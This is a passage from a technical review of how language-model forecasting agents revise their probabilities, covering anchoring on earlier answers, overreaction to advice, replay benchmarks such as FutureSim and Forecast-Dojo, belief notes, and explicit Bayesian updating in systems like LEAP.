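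Akke and colleagues still found overreaction after correcting for noise in the ratings. Their correction assumes that errors in successive ratings are independent, but the judge, GPT-5-mini, might misread a model's style in the same way every round. If half of each error carried over to the next rating, the correction would remove only half of the bias in movement. The researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose. The inferred beliefs correlated with the judge's ratings at 0.76 and gave similar results, so the judge is unlikely to be the only source of the apparent overreaction.

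The two studies are compatible, because a model could become too confident while elaborating its own argument and still give too much weight to a new experimental result. The tasks differ from news forecasting in that the experiments return numbers and the model chooses which evidence to collect.

Models can also stay too close to earlier material while overreacting to the latest data. The reasoning models proposed experiments similar to those already listed in their prompts, even when their stated intention was to explore. When the researchers removed the list but left the models a statistical tool fitted to the same results, the models' choices matched their stated intentions better, but the effect on performance was mixed.

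### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested whether models stick to their first answers. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability it gave to each. They then asked again, showing the model either its first answer or "xx" in its place. The same experiment can't be run on people, because they remember their first answers.

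When no other information was added, the model's confidence in its first answer was almost perfectly calibrated if that answer was hidden, but 21 points too high on average if it was visible. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, since it had produced that answer from the same question. It never changed a visible answer in this condition, but it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, which is a measure of how much its answers vary from run to run.

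In a separate task, the model had to identify the even number in a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed these false answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying the answer it was shown. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

In other prompts, the researchers included an invented answer from a second model and an invented accuracy for that model. When this advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible.

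Much of this switching was excessive. A forecaster who is 80% sure of an answer and learns that a source with 70% accuracy disagrees should drop to 63%. When Gemma's answer was hidden, its confidence changed by an average of 2.6 times the correct amount after opposing advice. A change that large would take the forecaster in this example from 80% to 37% and reverse the answer. Gemma's response to supporting advice was only about 10% too large.

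The model's attachment to its own answer counteracted this overreaction. After opposing advice, its confidence in its first answer averaged 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Hiding the answer removed the attachment but made the final confidence less accurate. Designers who hide an agent's old forecast should therefore check whether the agent gives contrary claims too much weight.

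It is less clear whether models stick only to their own answers. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the earlier answer came from another model of similar size, seeing that answer did not make Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden. The researchers attribute Gemma's tendency to keep its own visible answers to a drive for self-consistency.

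*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) reports a different result for Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice questions. After the model had answered correctly, Ni showed it a note recommending a wrong option. The model was less likely to switch when the prompt repeated its earlier reasoning and answer before the note, and the effect was similar whether the prompt attributed that text to the model or to another participant. The results could conflict because Gemma saw only the letter of an answer, while Qwen saw a full argument, which can be persuasive regardless of who wrote it. The different models and questions could also explain the conflict.

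Seeing its earlier answer can also keep a model from correcting a mistake. When the first answer was wrong and the prompt included a note naming the right option, the model gave the correct answer 80% of the time. When the prompt also repeated the model's mistaken reasoning, the figure fell to 23%. Both figures include corrections the model would have made without the note, so the difference shows how much the old reasoning reduced corrections overall, whether or not the note prompted them. An agent's belief notes usually contain arguments as well as a probability, so they could have the same effect.

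An earlier answer that a model can still see may influence even an unrelated judgement. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that placing a "yes" or "no" in a model's previous turn shifted its answer to a different question. This could affect an agent that makes several forecasts in one session. Starting a new session for each question would avoid the problem.

### Deference to other people's numbers

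Some of the advice Gemma received had a stated accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options, and the prompt included this explanation. Yet when this advice contradicted a hidden first answer, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

A group that agrees can also strongly influence a model's answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) covers 23 open-weight models. When a unanimous group gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned their own correct answers on average on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of fact-recall questions. Instructions could make the models rely more on their own answers, but the models then rejected the group's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

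Seeing its own answer helps a model resist this pressure. Ni cites work by Ni and Zou in which hiding an agent's earlier answer nearly doubled how often it gave in to a wrong majority. An agent can change its stated answer and still retain the information behind the original one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the premise behind an agent's original answer was still detectable in its internal activity after it gave in to a majority, even with that answer removed from the prompt.

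Models should defer to a source that knows more, but they can defer too little. In one version of EvolveCast, the prompt stated the crowd's current forecast. A model that copied this number onto the ten-point scale would have matched the direction of every large crowd move. But agreement with the direction of the crowd's moves fell from 35% to 31% for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 34% to 31% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and rose from 25% to 28% for the smallest. These models made little use of the crowd's valuable forecast, whereas the larger models in Murphy's trials forecast better when they could see the market price.

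To distinguish justified deference from anchoring, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) proposes showing a model a high number and a low one, first as relevant information and then as irrelevant. The pull of the numbers is

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{estimate}_{\text{low}})}{\ln(\text{number}_{\text{high}}) - \ln(\text{number}_{\text{low}})}$$

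An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved in proportion to it. The formula is for quantities such as distances or prices. For probabilities, an experimenter could replace the logarithms with log odds.

A test of this kind could separate the possible faults in the bill example. The experimenter would give the agent all the dated evidence, which warrants 39%, and change only the old forecast in the prompt. If the agent answers 48% when the prompt contains no old forecast, it has misjudged the evidence. If it then answers 40% when told its old forecast was 30%, and 56% when told it was 70%, the index is 0.38. It should be 0, because the agent already has all the evidence. If the index falls to 0.10 when the prompt attributes the same old forecasts to someone else, most of the pull comes from presenting them as the agent's own. Each answer would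 have to be an average of many runs, since two single runs can easily differ by 16 points through noise alone.

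## Replayed news: agents that return to the same questions

In the controlled tests, models answered twice in quick succession, and the experimenters usually supplied the evidence. A working agent returns to a question over days or weeks while handling others, and must find the news itself. Replay environments recreate these conditions with past events. The two main ones are *FutureSim* (Goel et al., May 2026) and *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye et al., September 2026). In *FutureSim*, agents that started with bad forecasts never recovered from them. In *Forecast-Dojo*, giving agents their earlier forecasts and notes made little difference to accuracy.

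### Three months of news and 330 questions

*FutureSim* starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions, which resolve between 1 January and 28 March 2026. Goel and colleagues generated the questions from Al Jazeera articles, and about three quarters concern international politics, wars or sport. Agents have to think of the possible answers themselves and can name up to five. Asked who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister, GPT 5.5 gave 34% in one forecast to Balendra Shah, who got the job, and 43% to four other people combined.

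The agents search an archive of 7.1 million news articles, which grows by 244,000 during the simulation. Submitting a forecast and moving to the next day are the only actions that affect the simulation. Agents can leave a question alone for as long as they like. When a question resolves, they see the answer and their score. Goel and colleagues told agents to maximize the sum of their daily scores, so a bad forecast hurts the total more the longer the agent leaves it unchanged.

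With this freedom, some agents hardly updated. In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then skipped from one day to the next, so Goel and colleagues added prompts encouraging updates. In the final runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro revised its forecast on almost every question, while GLM 5.1 made the fewest updates. Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on only 37% of the questions. GPT 5.5 did best, but its top answer was right only about 25% of the time. On the Nepal question, its revisions lagged slightly behind those of the prediction market Polymarket, which the researchers attributed to missing sources such as social media posts.

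### Starting from another agent's bad forecasts

Agents that start with different forecasts have different amounts of room to improve, so Goel and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving all five agents the first forecasts of Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest. These forecasts had a negative Brier skill score, which is worse than making no forecast. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen barely improved. No agent's score had reached zero by the end, even though the agents could see their forecasts losing points as questions resolved. Goel and colleagues conclude that frontier agents fail to move away from bad anchors.

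An agent should not have needed much foresight to reach a skill score of zero. Suppose it inherits a forecast that gives one answer 60% when the evidence warrants 20%. The expected skill score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.6², or −0.12. Cutting the forecast to 20% would raise the expected score to 0.04, and cutting it to 0% would raise it to zero.

The starting forecasts clearly mattered. The agents finished above zero when they made their own first forecasts in the same harness, with the same news and the same archive to search. A difference in the available evidence therefore cannot explain the different results.

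The instructions might explain this failure. Goel and colleagues ran the test in their custom harness, and the prompt in their appendix includes the instruction "Do NOT re-predict questions from scratch unless you find specific new evidence." They also told agents to skip questions with no new evidence. An agent that inherited a 60% forecast, thought 20% was right and found no new article would have to leave the forecast at 60% to follow these instructions, which would look the same as anchoring. Agents did have some room for correction, because they were also told to make sure each forecast was up to date on the day before the question resolved. Rerunning the test without the instruction not to re-predict would show how much of the failure it caused.

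The agents may also have failed to reopen questions, a separate problem from reopening them and staying too close to the old forecast. There were only 46 questions on which every agent revised the inherited forecast at least once, and scores on those rose very fast. Goel and colleagues point out that these questions probably had strong news, so they are not typical. Still, the agents could abandon an inherited forecast once they returned to it. The agents that improved most in this test had also taken more actions in the main runs. If the main problem is failing to reopen questions, a review schedule would help more than hiding the old forecast.

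An average score of zero was also harder to reach because a question's score stays in the average from the day it resolves until the end of the simulation. Of the 330 questions, 122 resolved in January, the earliest eight days after the start. An agent that needed a few weeks to discover how bad its forecasts were would have needed good scores later to offset its early losses.

Oddly, Qwen barely improved from these starting forecasts, although its score rose from negative to positive in the main benchmark with the same harness. The bad starting numbers therefore can't be the whole explanation, even for Qwen, which produced them.

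### Updating for months or asking once

Goel and colleagues also tested GPT 5.5 without its earlier forecasts. In the simulation, where it updated its forecasts in sequence, its final forecasts were right on 24.8% of the questions. When the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before resolution and without any earlier forecast, it got 31.2% right, about 21 more questions. The sequential run used the coding tool Codex and a plainer prompt with no rule against re-predicting, so that rule cannot explain the gap.

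Either anchoring or limited attention could explain it. GPT 5.5 took about 3,700 turns over the simulation, or 11 per question, and had to decide every day which questions to work on. In the fresh condition, it could concentrate on one question at a time. The amount of searching matters a lot on these questions. When the researchers limited GPT 5.5 to the results of a single search on the question's title, also a day before resolution, it got half as many right as with a full search.

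The researchers could have separated the two explanations by giving GPT 5.5 a separate session for each question and showing it the old forecast in only half of the sessions. They would then have measured anchoring while holding attention constant.

The fresh forecasts also did not significantly improve the Brier skill score, which measures the quality of the probabilities. Accuracy can rise while this score barely changes. If a forecaster names one answer per question, always with probability $p$, and is right on a share $a$ of them, its average skill score is $2pa - p^2$. It scores 0.059 if it is right 24.8% of the time and states 30%, and 0.062 if it is right 31.2% of the time but states 50%. Goel and colleagues similarly attribute their result to a poor distribution of probabilities across the answers. The fresh forecasts would therefore help someone who only wants the most likely answer,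 but would add little for someone who uses the probabilities.

Returning to questions can also do harm. In another run, GPT 5.5 received no news after the first day. Its accuracy fell to 17.9%, as expected, but its skill score also turned negative because it kept updating anyway and became more confident in what it already believed. Similar entrenchment appeared in the controlled tests within a single chain of reasoning. The rule against re-predicting is therefore useful because it discourages updates made without new information, but it also discourages agents from correcting forecasts that were bad from the start.

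### Memory in *FutureSim*

The custom harness clears an agent's conversation after each simulated day. The agent can keep a note of up to 1,000 characters on each question and can also record general lessons, such as a reminder that it has been overconfident about elections. When Goel and colleagues removed this memory, all three models they tested did worse.

The test removed several things at once, including the lessons that agents had drawn from resolved questions. It probably did not remove their old forecasts, because the environment lists them in the question file. If so, the agents without memory could still see their old forecasts but no longer knew what evidence was behind them, so they could easily count the same evidence twice. The result supports keeping notes alongside an old forecast, but it doesn't show whether an agent with neither would do better or worse.

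Agents also made the overconfident mistakes mentioned earlier when they treated their old notes as fact, so the result shows only that memory helped these three models more than it hurt them.

### Twelve models on fixed dates

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues fixed the forecast dates in advance, so the agents didn't decide when to update. They used 230 Polymarket events from March to June 2026, with 797 forecast dates in all. Each of the 12 models made four separate runs, and each forecast had its own new session, which covered only one question. Most events had only three forecast dates, so the agents returned to them far fewer times than *FutureSim* allows. Another 1,338 earlier events are for training, and fine-tuning a model on research records from some of them improved its forecasts of the later events.

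The model made forecasts under three conditions. In the first, it had no tools. In the second, it could search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations, but it started from scratch on each date. In the third, it had the same tools and the belief notes from its previous forecast.

The notes must contain the current probabilities, the open questions and a dated list of evidence. For each piece of evidence, the agent records which answers it makes more or less likely, where it came from, and any doubts about its quality. The agent may mark an old entry as superseded but may not delete it. This format addresses both dangers described earlier, because the agent can see which evidence it has already counted and whether an old claim came from a weak source.

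Even so, the notes lowered (improved) the Brier score for only six of the twelve models and raised it for the other six. The table shows the results for the five proprietary models, on Brier's original scale.

| Model | Brier score without notes | Brier score with notes | Cost per forecast without notes | Cost per forecast with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.554 | 0.546 | $4.45 | $3.38 |
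| GPT-5.5 | 0.564 | 0.571 | $5.85 | $3.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.586 | 0.583 | $4.49 | $3.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.589 | 0.605 | $2.74 | $2.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.603 | 0.598 | $2.91 | $2.66 |

Some of the improvements came from fewer unusable outputs rather than better judgement. Ye and colleagues replaced each unusable output with equal probabilities for all the answers, which scored 0.771 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol produced unusable output on 4.5% of forecasts without notes and 0.5% with them. That drop alone should improve its average score by about 0.009, slightly more than its whole improvement in the table. In the cases where both versions gave a usable forecast, the notes made the score worse by 0.001. The other five models that improved also had fewer unusable outputs, although for two of them the drop was less than 0.1 percentage points.

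Claude Opus 4.8 had no unusable outputs in either condition, and its score got worse by 0.016. Its average scores varied by less than 0.01 between runs, so noise is unlikely to explain the change. An agent's designers should therefore test notes with the model they plan to use.

These averages slightly understate the effect of the notes in either direction, because no notes exist at the first forecast on each event. First forecasts make up 29% of the total, so the average effect on later forecasts must be about 1.4 times the overall difference.

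### What the notes saved

The notes reduced the cost of research for all five proprietary models, by 8% to 33% (median 24%). The two conditions cost about the same on the first date, as expected, and the savings came later. They were largest when little had happened since the last forecast, which suggests that agents with notes avoided repeating old research. Ye and colleagues did not compare dollar costs for the other seven models because the prices of those models depend on who runs them.

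Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how the forecasts will be used. For GPT-5.5, notes saved $1.95 per forecast, but the score got worse by 0.007, or roughly 0.0035 on the one-probability scale. If each unit of Brier score costs users $20 a day, as in the earlier example, this loss would cancel the saving after about 28 days. However, the confidence interval for the change in score includes zero, so the notes may not have made the forecasts worse.

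### New evidence and improvement

Agents without notes improved about ten times as much between forecasts when there was a lot of new evidence (0.071) as when there was little (0.007). Agents with notes showed a similar pattern, and models without tools hardly changed however much new evidence there was. Ye and colleagues measured new evidence by the average number of new entries in the other models' notes, which was below about 1.5 in the quarter of cases with the least new evidence and at least 4 in the quarter with the most.

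The counts miss anything that all the models overlooked, and they don't distinguish a decisive court ruling from a routine press report. They also can't show whether the agents moved by the right amount because, as in the earlier worked example, moving half as far as the evidence warrants improves the score as much as moving one and a half times as far.

Across the 12 models, those that recorded more new evidence tended to improve more over the life of an event (correlation 0.74). The number of searches was less closely correlated with improvement (0.31). With only 12 models, both figures are rough, and ignoring small differences in how the models typed the answers lowers the first to 0.60.

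### Agents compared with the market

Ye and colleagues also divided each event into early, middle and late stages and compared the agents with Polymarket's prices, which the agents never saw.

| Forecaster | Early Brier score | Late Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without notes | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.064 |
| Agents with notes | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.059 |
| Market | 0.597 | 0.438 | 0.159 |

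The market was more accurate than the agents from the beginning and improved about two and a half times as much. Agents that kept notes from earlier forecasts improved almost as much as agents that started fresh, so anchoring on old notes can explain very little of the gap. The agents without notes also fell further behind the market as events went on, even though they had nothing to anchor on.

The comparison somewhat favours the market. Ye and colleagues used its price movements to exclude uninformative events. If the price of the correct answer moved by less than 50 points in total, they kept the event only if that price rose overall. This removed some of the events on which the market got worse. The effect is probably limited, since this filter and a check that the outcome had not been obvious together removed only 45 of the 423 events that had reached that stage. Ye and colleagues also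 preferred forecast dates with large price movements, which may have helped the market because it had already reacted to news that might not yet have been in the archive.

Traders may have known more. A recent replay study provides some evidence for this and tests memory more tightly than either *FutureSim* or *Forecast-Dojo* does.

### Keeping the search results the same

In both environments, agents choose their own searches, so agents with notes may read different articles from agents without them. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) removed this difference in *ForecastGym*. Every two days in September 2026, they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market. They replayed the recordings to models after the outcomes were known.

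Recording search results in advance also prevents leaks. When the researchers repeated some of the searches after 60 of the questions had been settled, one service's results practically revealed the outcome for 92% of them, even with a filter for earlier dates. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 using those results and 0.224 using the results recorded in advance from the main service. *FutureSim* and *Forecast-Dojo* reduce this risk by using stored news articles instead of a live search engine.

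In the memory test, Gemini 3.8 Flash always received the same recorded search results on each date, except for the differences shown below. The scores use the one-probability scale and are averaged over all dates for each question.

| What Gemini had to work with | Brier score | Average change between forecasts | Changes in the market's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New results, old forecast, its rationale and notes | 0.228 | 4.5 points | 59% |
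| New results, old forecast and its rationale | 0.232 | 4.9 points | 59% |
| New results only | 0.237 | 8.4 points | 50% |
| All results so far, no old forecast | 0.232 | 5.9 points | 49% |
| Keyword search of all results so far, no old forecast | 0.241 | 7.5 points | 46% |

Gemini did significantly worse with only the new results than with its full memory, but it had also lost the earlier results, so its old forecasts may not have helped. A fairer test of anchoring compares full memory with rereading all the results so far without the old forecast. If seeing that forecast made Gemini's predictions worse, it should have scored better without it. But its score was 0.004 worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 better to 0.012 worse, so any harm from anchoring in this test was probably small. Rereading everything also used twice as much input text as keeping notes.

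However, the prompt for the first condition included an instruction to treat Gemini's old forecasts as one input among others and "not anchor on them if the evidence now points elsewhere". The test therefore measures anchoring after a warning. It also covers only one model and questions that closed within two weeks.

Run-to-run noise could produce many of the larger changes in the third row, which look like overreaction. If two independent runs each have a standard deviation of 5 points, their forecasts will differ by 5.6 points on average even when nothing has happened. Tao and colleagues interpret the smaller changes in the first row, about three quarters the size of the market's, as mild underreaction. They may be right, but a forecaster with less information than the market should move less anyway.

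The traders did seem to have more information. The researchers had a language model examine the cases in which forecasts trailed the market by more than 0.1. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. A better updating rule would not have helped an agent that had only those projections.

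Old notes did mislead the models on one question, whether Norway's central bank would raise interest rates in September. All four models kept emphasizing softer inflation in their notes, and their forecasts drifted down while the market's rose. The bank raised rates. Tao and colleagues chose this case because it was the largest miss that all the models shared while the market was right, so it shows how notes can perpetuate a misreading but not how often they do.

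Their data also suggest that an agent shouldn't decide when to reopen a question by counting new search results. More than 40% of the web addresses were new at every collection, so an agent relying on a raw count would update nearly every time. The size of the models' updates barely correlated with the share of new addresses. Ye and colleagues found a clear relationship because they counted only evidence that models had judged worth recording.

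### Why the studies disagree

The environments put agents in different situations, which explains much of the disagreement.

| | Goel and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | Another agent's, in the anchoring test | The agent's own | The agent's own |
| When agents forecast | Whenever they choose | On fixed dates, usually three | Every two days |
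| Questions per session | Up to 330 | One | One |
| Older evidence without notes | Available, if the agent has time to search again | Available, at the cost of new searches | Unavailable, unless the test supplies it |
| Effect of memory on scores | Better for three models | Mixed across 12 models | Slightly better for one model |

Memory helped most when agents could not easily recover the old evidence. An agent in *Forecast-Dojo* has a whole session and up to 400 tool calls for one question, so it can redo its research if it has no notes. This takes more work, but its forecasts are about as good as with notes. An agent in *FutureSim* can't redo its research for hundreds of questions every day, and an agent in the new-results-only condition of *ForecastGym* can't redo it at all.

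Anchoring is also much easier to detect when the first forecast is bad. Suppose an agent always moves only two thirds of the way from its old forecast to the one the evidence supports. If its own old forecast is 6 points off, it ends up 2 points off, which adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. If it inherits a forecast that is 45 points off, it ends up 15 points off, which adds 0.0225, more than 50 times as much, even though the agent is equally anchored in both cases. The results from *Forecast-Dojo* and *ForecastGym* therefore don't rule out anchoring, but they suggest that it does little harm to accuracy when agents start from reasonable forecasts of their own.

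Ye and colleagues' agents had to produce a new forecast on every fixed date, so their results don't show whether they would have forgotten a question or decided that it wasn't worth reopening. *FutureSim* leaves that decision to its agents, and several made it badly. An agent might therefore do well on a fixed schedule but poorly when it has to choose which of 330 forecasts to revisit.

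## Comparisons of agent designs: what to carry from one estimate to the next

The replay studies gave agents all their notes together, so a designer cannot tell from these studies which parts are worth carrying forward. Other researchers have tested the parts separately, mostly within a single research session. In such a session, an agent revises its estimate several times in a few minutes, so its revisions come from finding and rethinking old information, not from new events.

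### One session, step by step

Murphy's agent, introduced in the opening section, is called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. At each step, the model writes its updated belief notes and its next action in a single response. It must explain why its estimate changed and cite the search result behind each piece of evidence. The lists of evidence should grow from step to step. The harness carries out the action, removes material from after the forecast date, and adds the rest to the history.

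Despite its name, the agent never calculates a likelihood ratio. Murphy describes the notes as a scaffold for the model's working memory, and the model revises the probability without a fixed rule.

In the WorldAtlas run described earlier, the estimate went from 0.50 to 0.05, then to 0.65, and ended at 0.28. The fall to 0.05, the lowest value the instructions allow, was probably premature, since the agent had not yet read about the executive order. A coherent forecaster with an estimate of 0.05 should later reach 0.65 at most one time in 13, because otherwise its later estimates would average more than 0.05.

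The agent held at 0.65 for the next seven steps, which looks reasonable because most of those searches found nothing useful. But Murphy traces the final drop to two clues the agent already had: a page address that looked like that of an old static page, and maps that somebody has to edit by hand. If he is right, the agent underreacted to evidence in its own history until it had to commit to an answer.

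### What the notes add

Murphy compared agents with and without the notes on ForecastBench. Half of his 400 questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data such as share prices, temperatures and conflict records. Adding the notes raised the Brier Index by 3.00 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.99 for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it by 0.42 for GPT-5.4. A rise from 70 to 73 on this index corresponds to a fall in mean Brier score from 0.090 to 0.073. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 5.1 points for Pro, but it calculated the index from absolute error.

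The notes also made the agent more consistent, cutting Pro's average run-to-run noise on market questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. This probably explains only part of the gain in accuracy. Murphy averages five runs, which cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth, so at these average noise levels the reduction would improve the Brier score by less than 0.002. The true figure could be several times larger if a few questions produced most of the noise, but the notes also seem to have moved the average forecast closer to the truth.

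The notes may not explain all of the improvement, because the two sets of instructions differ in other ways. As printed in the paper, only the version with notes instructs the model to start from a base rate (how often similar events happen) and to consider how recent and authoritative its sources are. Only about 12% of the market questions resolved as "yes", so an agent that starts from base rates would tend to give lower, more accurate and more consistent forecasts even without notes. A better test would give both versions the same instructions apart from those about notes.

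The fallback rule also differs: if an agent fails to submit in time, the harness can use the last probability in its notes, or 50% if it doesn't keep notes. If four runs produce 5% and the fifth defaults to 50%, their standard deviation is 20 points. Time-outs and unreadable answers made up only 0.6% of runs in Murphy's earlier experiments, so the difference in fallback rules may have had little effect.

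Murphy removed the notes as a whole, so his result doesn't show whether the probability, the lists of evidence or the open questions accounted for the effect. This matters for anchoring because a designer would like to keep the useful parts and drop the old probability.

### Keeping only the latest notes

An agent that keeps notes could in principle discard the search results behind them. Murphy compared a version that keeps only the instructions, the latest notes and the newest result with the standard version, which keeps everything, including older results and reasoning. The comparison did not settle which is more accurate, and he calls it exploratory because it left out questions on which either version failed to submit a forecast.

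This is the closest a single session comes to returning on a later date with only notes. If the latest notes were enough, an agent could safely store a page of text between dates instead of an archive. Otherwise, each rewrite would lose evidence that the agent might need later. In the WorldAtlas run, the list of evidence against did not yet include the two clues that produced the final drop. An agent that kept only its notes might have lost those clues before understanding what they meant.

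Discarding old results also reduces cost by less than it reduces the amount of text read. Over ten steps with a search after each of the first nine, the full version reads search results 45 times, counting repeats, and the latest-notes version reads them 9 times. But Google charges about a quarter of the normal price for text that a model has just read in the same order. The 36 repeat readings therefore cost about as much as 9 new ones, so the full version costs about twice as much for search results.

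### Applying Bayes' rule explicitly

If a model revises its probabilities by feel, a designer might hope to do better by having it judge only the evidence and leaving the arithmetic to a formula. Murphy tried this with the typicality ratings mentioned earlier, on 80 questions and with evidence that his agent had already collected. Gemini 3 Flash rated the results of each search from 0 to 10, once on the assumption that the event would happen and once on the assumption that it would not. If these ratings are $r_1$ and $r_0$, the log likelihood ratio is

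$$\lambda = \ln\frac{r_1 + 0.5}{r_0 + 0.5}$$

The added 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite weight. It also limits the ratio for any one search to 21.

The factor $\alpha$ introduced earlier then reduces the weight of each value, which is necessary because small errors accumulate. If eight searches find much the same coverage and the model gives ratings of 7 and 5 each time, each search has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, but together they raise a forecast from 50% to 92%. With $\alpha = 0.35$, the forecast rises only to 70%.

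Murphy varied what the rating model could see, and chose the best $\alpha$ for each version.

| Basis of the forecast | Best $\alpha$ | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast only | – | 63.08 |
| Ratings of new results | 0.05 | 63.11 |
| Ratings that take account of the query and all earlier results | 0.00 | 63.08 |
| Ratings that take account of the query and the notes | 0.35 | 64.93 |
| Ratings of summarized results, given the query, notes and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.73 |
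| The agent's own probability | – | 70.38 |

When the rating model did not have access to earlier evidence, the best choice was to ignore almost all of its output. This fits double counting, since the model could not identify which news was already in the forecast. But double counting can't be the whole explanation, because even when the model received every earlier result in full, the best $\alpha$ was zero, so its ratings did not help at all. Short notes helped more than the complete record, perhaps because a search returns over 7,500 characters on average and the model fails to pick out what is new. The added value of the notes is uncertain. When Murphy removed them from the best version, the mean Brier score worsened by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.012 better to 0.029 worse.

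The starting forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.117 for the best explicit update formula and 0.088 for the agent's own probabilities. The formula therefore achieved about 40% of the improvement that the agent made using its own judgment on the same evidence, even though Murphy had chosen $\alpha$ to suit these questions.

However, the formula started from worse forecasts than it needed to. It used the market price where there was one and 50% everywhere else. Judging by the number of outcomes, about 37 of the 80 questions had no market price, and their 50% forecasts account for more than four fifths of the starting error. Some of these questions were very easy, such as whether conflict deaths in a country would exceed ten times their usual level, which never happened in Murphy's sample. Elsewhere in the paper, he reports that forecasting the base rate for each type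 of question scores 58.3 on questions from data sources, where forecasting 50% scores 50. As a rough estimate, starting the 37 questions from base rates would have raised the starting forecast's score from 63 to about 68, which is already better than the best explicit update. Bad priors may therefore explain the experiment's results as much as bad likelihoods do.

### LEAP's item-by-item likelihoods

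*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports that explicit updating improves forecasts. Its system collects evidence, then shows a model the question and one article or extract at a time, without any other evidence or a running estimate. For questions with a fixed list of answers, the model judges which answers the item supports or opposes. Fixed tables turn these judgements into likelihoods, and a formula combines them with a prior. The prior comes from historical data when they exist and otherwise from the model's background knowledge.

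LEAP also discounts evidence, but in several smaller ways. The model labels each item with its underlying source, and the system keeps only one item per source, so two newspaper reports of the bill's committee vote should count once. The system repeats each judgement up to ten times and weakens the likelihood when the answers disagree. It also gives less weight to items that only provide context, and uses at most six items per question.

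Partial overlap remains a problem. If LEAP groups the columnist's article with the committee vote, it may discard her own count of supporters, and if it treats the article as separate, it counts the vote twice.

LEAP was compared with a single prompt in which the same model forecast from all the same evidence. On 347 tasks with five models, LEAP chose the correct answer more often for every model. Its Brier score was better for three of them, with the largest change from 0.297 to 0.192 for Grok 4.20 Fast, and slightly worse for the other two. The paper averages Brier scores over the possible answers, so they aren't comparable with Murphy's. Under this definition, assigning equal probabilities to the answers scores 0.25 on a question with two answers and 0.19 on one with four, so LEAP's scores of 0.19 to 0.25 look unremarkable even where they are better than the single prompt's.

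Chen and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed, using GPT-5.4 mini on a subset of 60 tasks. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a forecaster's confidence in its top answer and how often that answer is right.

| Version | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single prompt with LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| Average of two such prompts | 0.250 | 0.147 |
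| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated judgements | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

LEAP did worse than the single prompt without a prior, which supports the suspicion that poor starting points held back Murphy's version. But a good prior doesn't fully explain LEAP's advantage, since giving the same prior to the single prompt closed less than a third of the gap. Grouping by source mainly improved calibration, as expected if repeated reports had been making forecasts too confident.

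Evidence can still count twice if it also enters through the prior. In one worked example, LEAP forecasts the daily high of Apple's share price. The prior comes from the last seven daily highs and has a mean of \$250.74. The first item of evidence is the previous daily high, also \$250.74, which the formula treats as new information. Leaving that item out would have widened the standard deviation of the forecast from \$5.70 to \$6.40. An agent that used yesterday's forecast as today's prior would risk the same double counting with every article it had already read.

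### Why explicit updating helped in one study and not the other

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single reading of all the evidence, while Murphy compared his formula with an agent that had revised its notes throughout the search. Explicit updating could therefore be better than reading everything at once and still worse than keeping good notes. Murphy's agent also had the advantage of having chosen the searches to answer its own open questions, so the evidence suited its way of reasoning.

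The tasks also differ, since only 157 of Chen and colleagues' 347 are forecasting questions. The other 190 have answers that already exist, such as the name of a cathedral that fits several clues, and the researchers rewrote them with a list of possible answers. A single document can settle a question like that, which rarely happens with a forecast. LEAP also did better on the forecasting questions in the 60-task subset, but there were few of them. The breakdown by task type is also rough, because no weighting of the three types reproduces both methods' overall results on the paper's main composite score.

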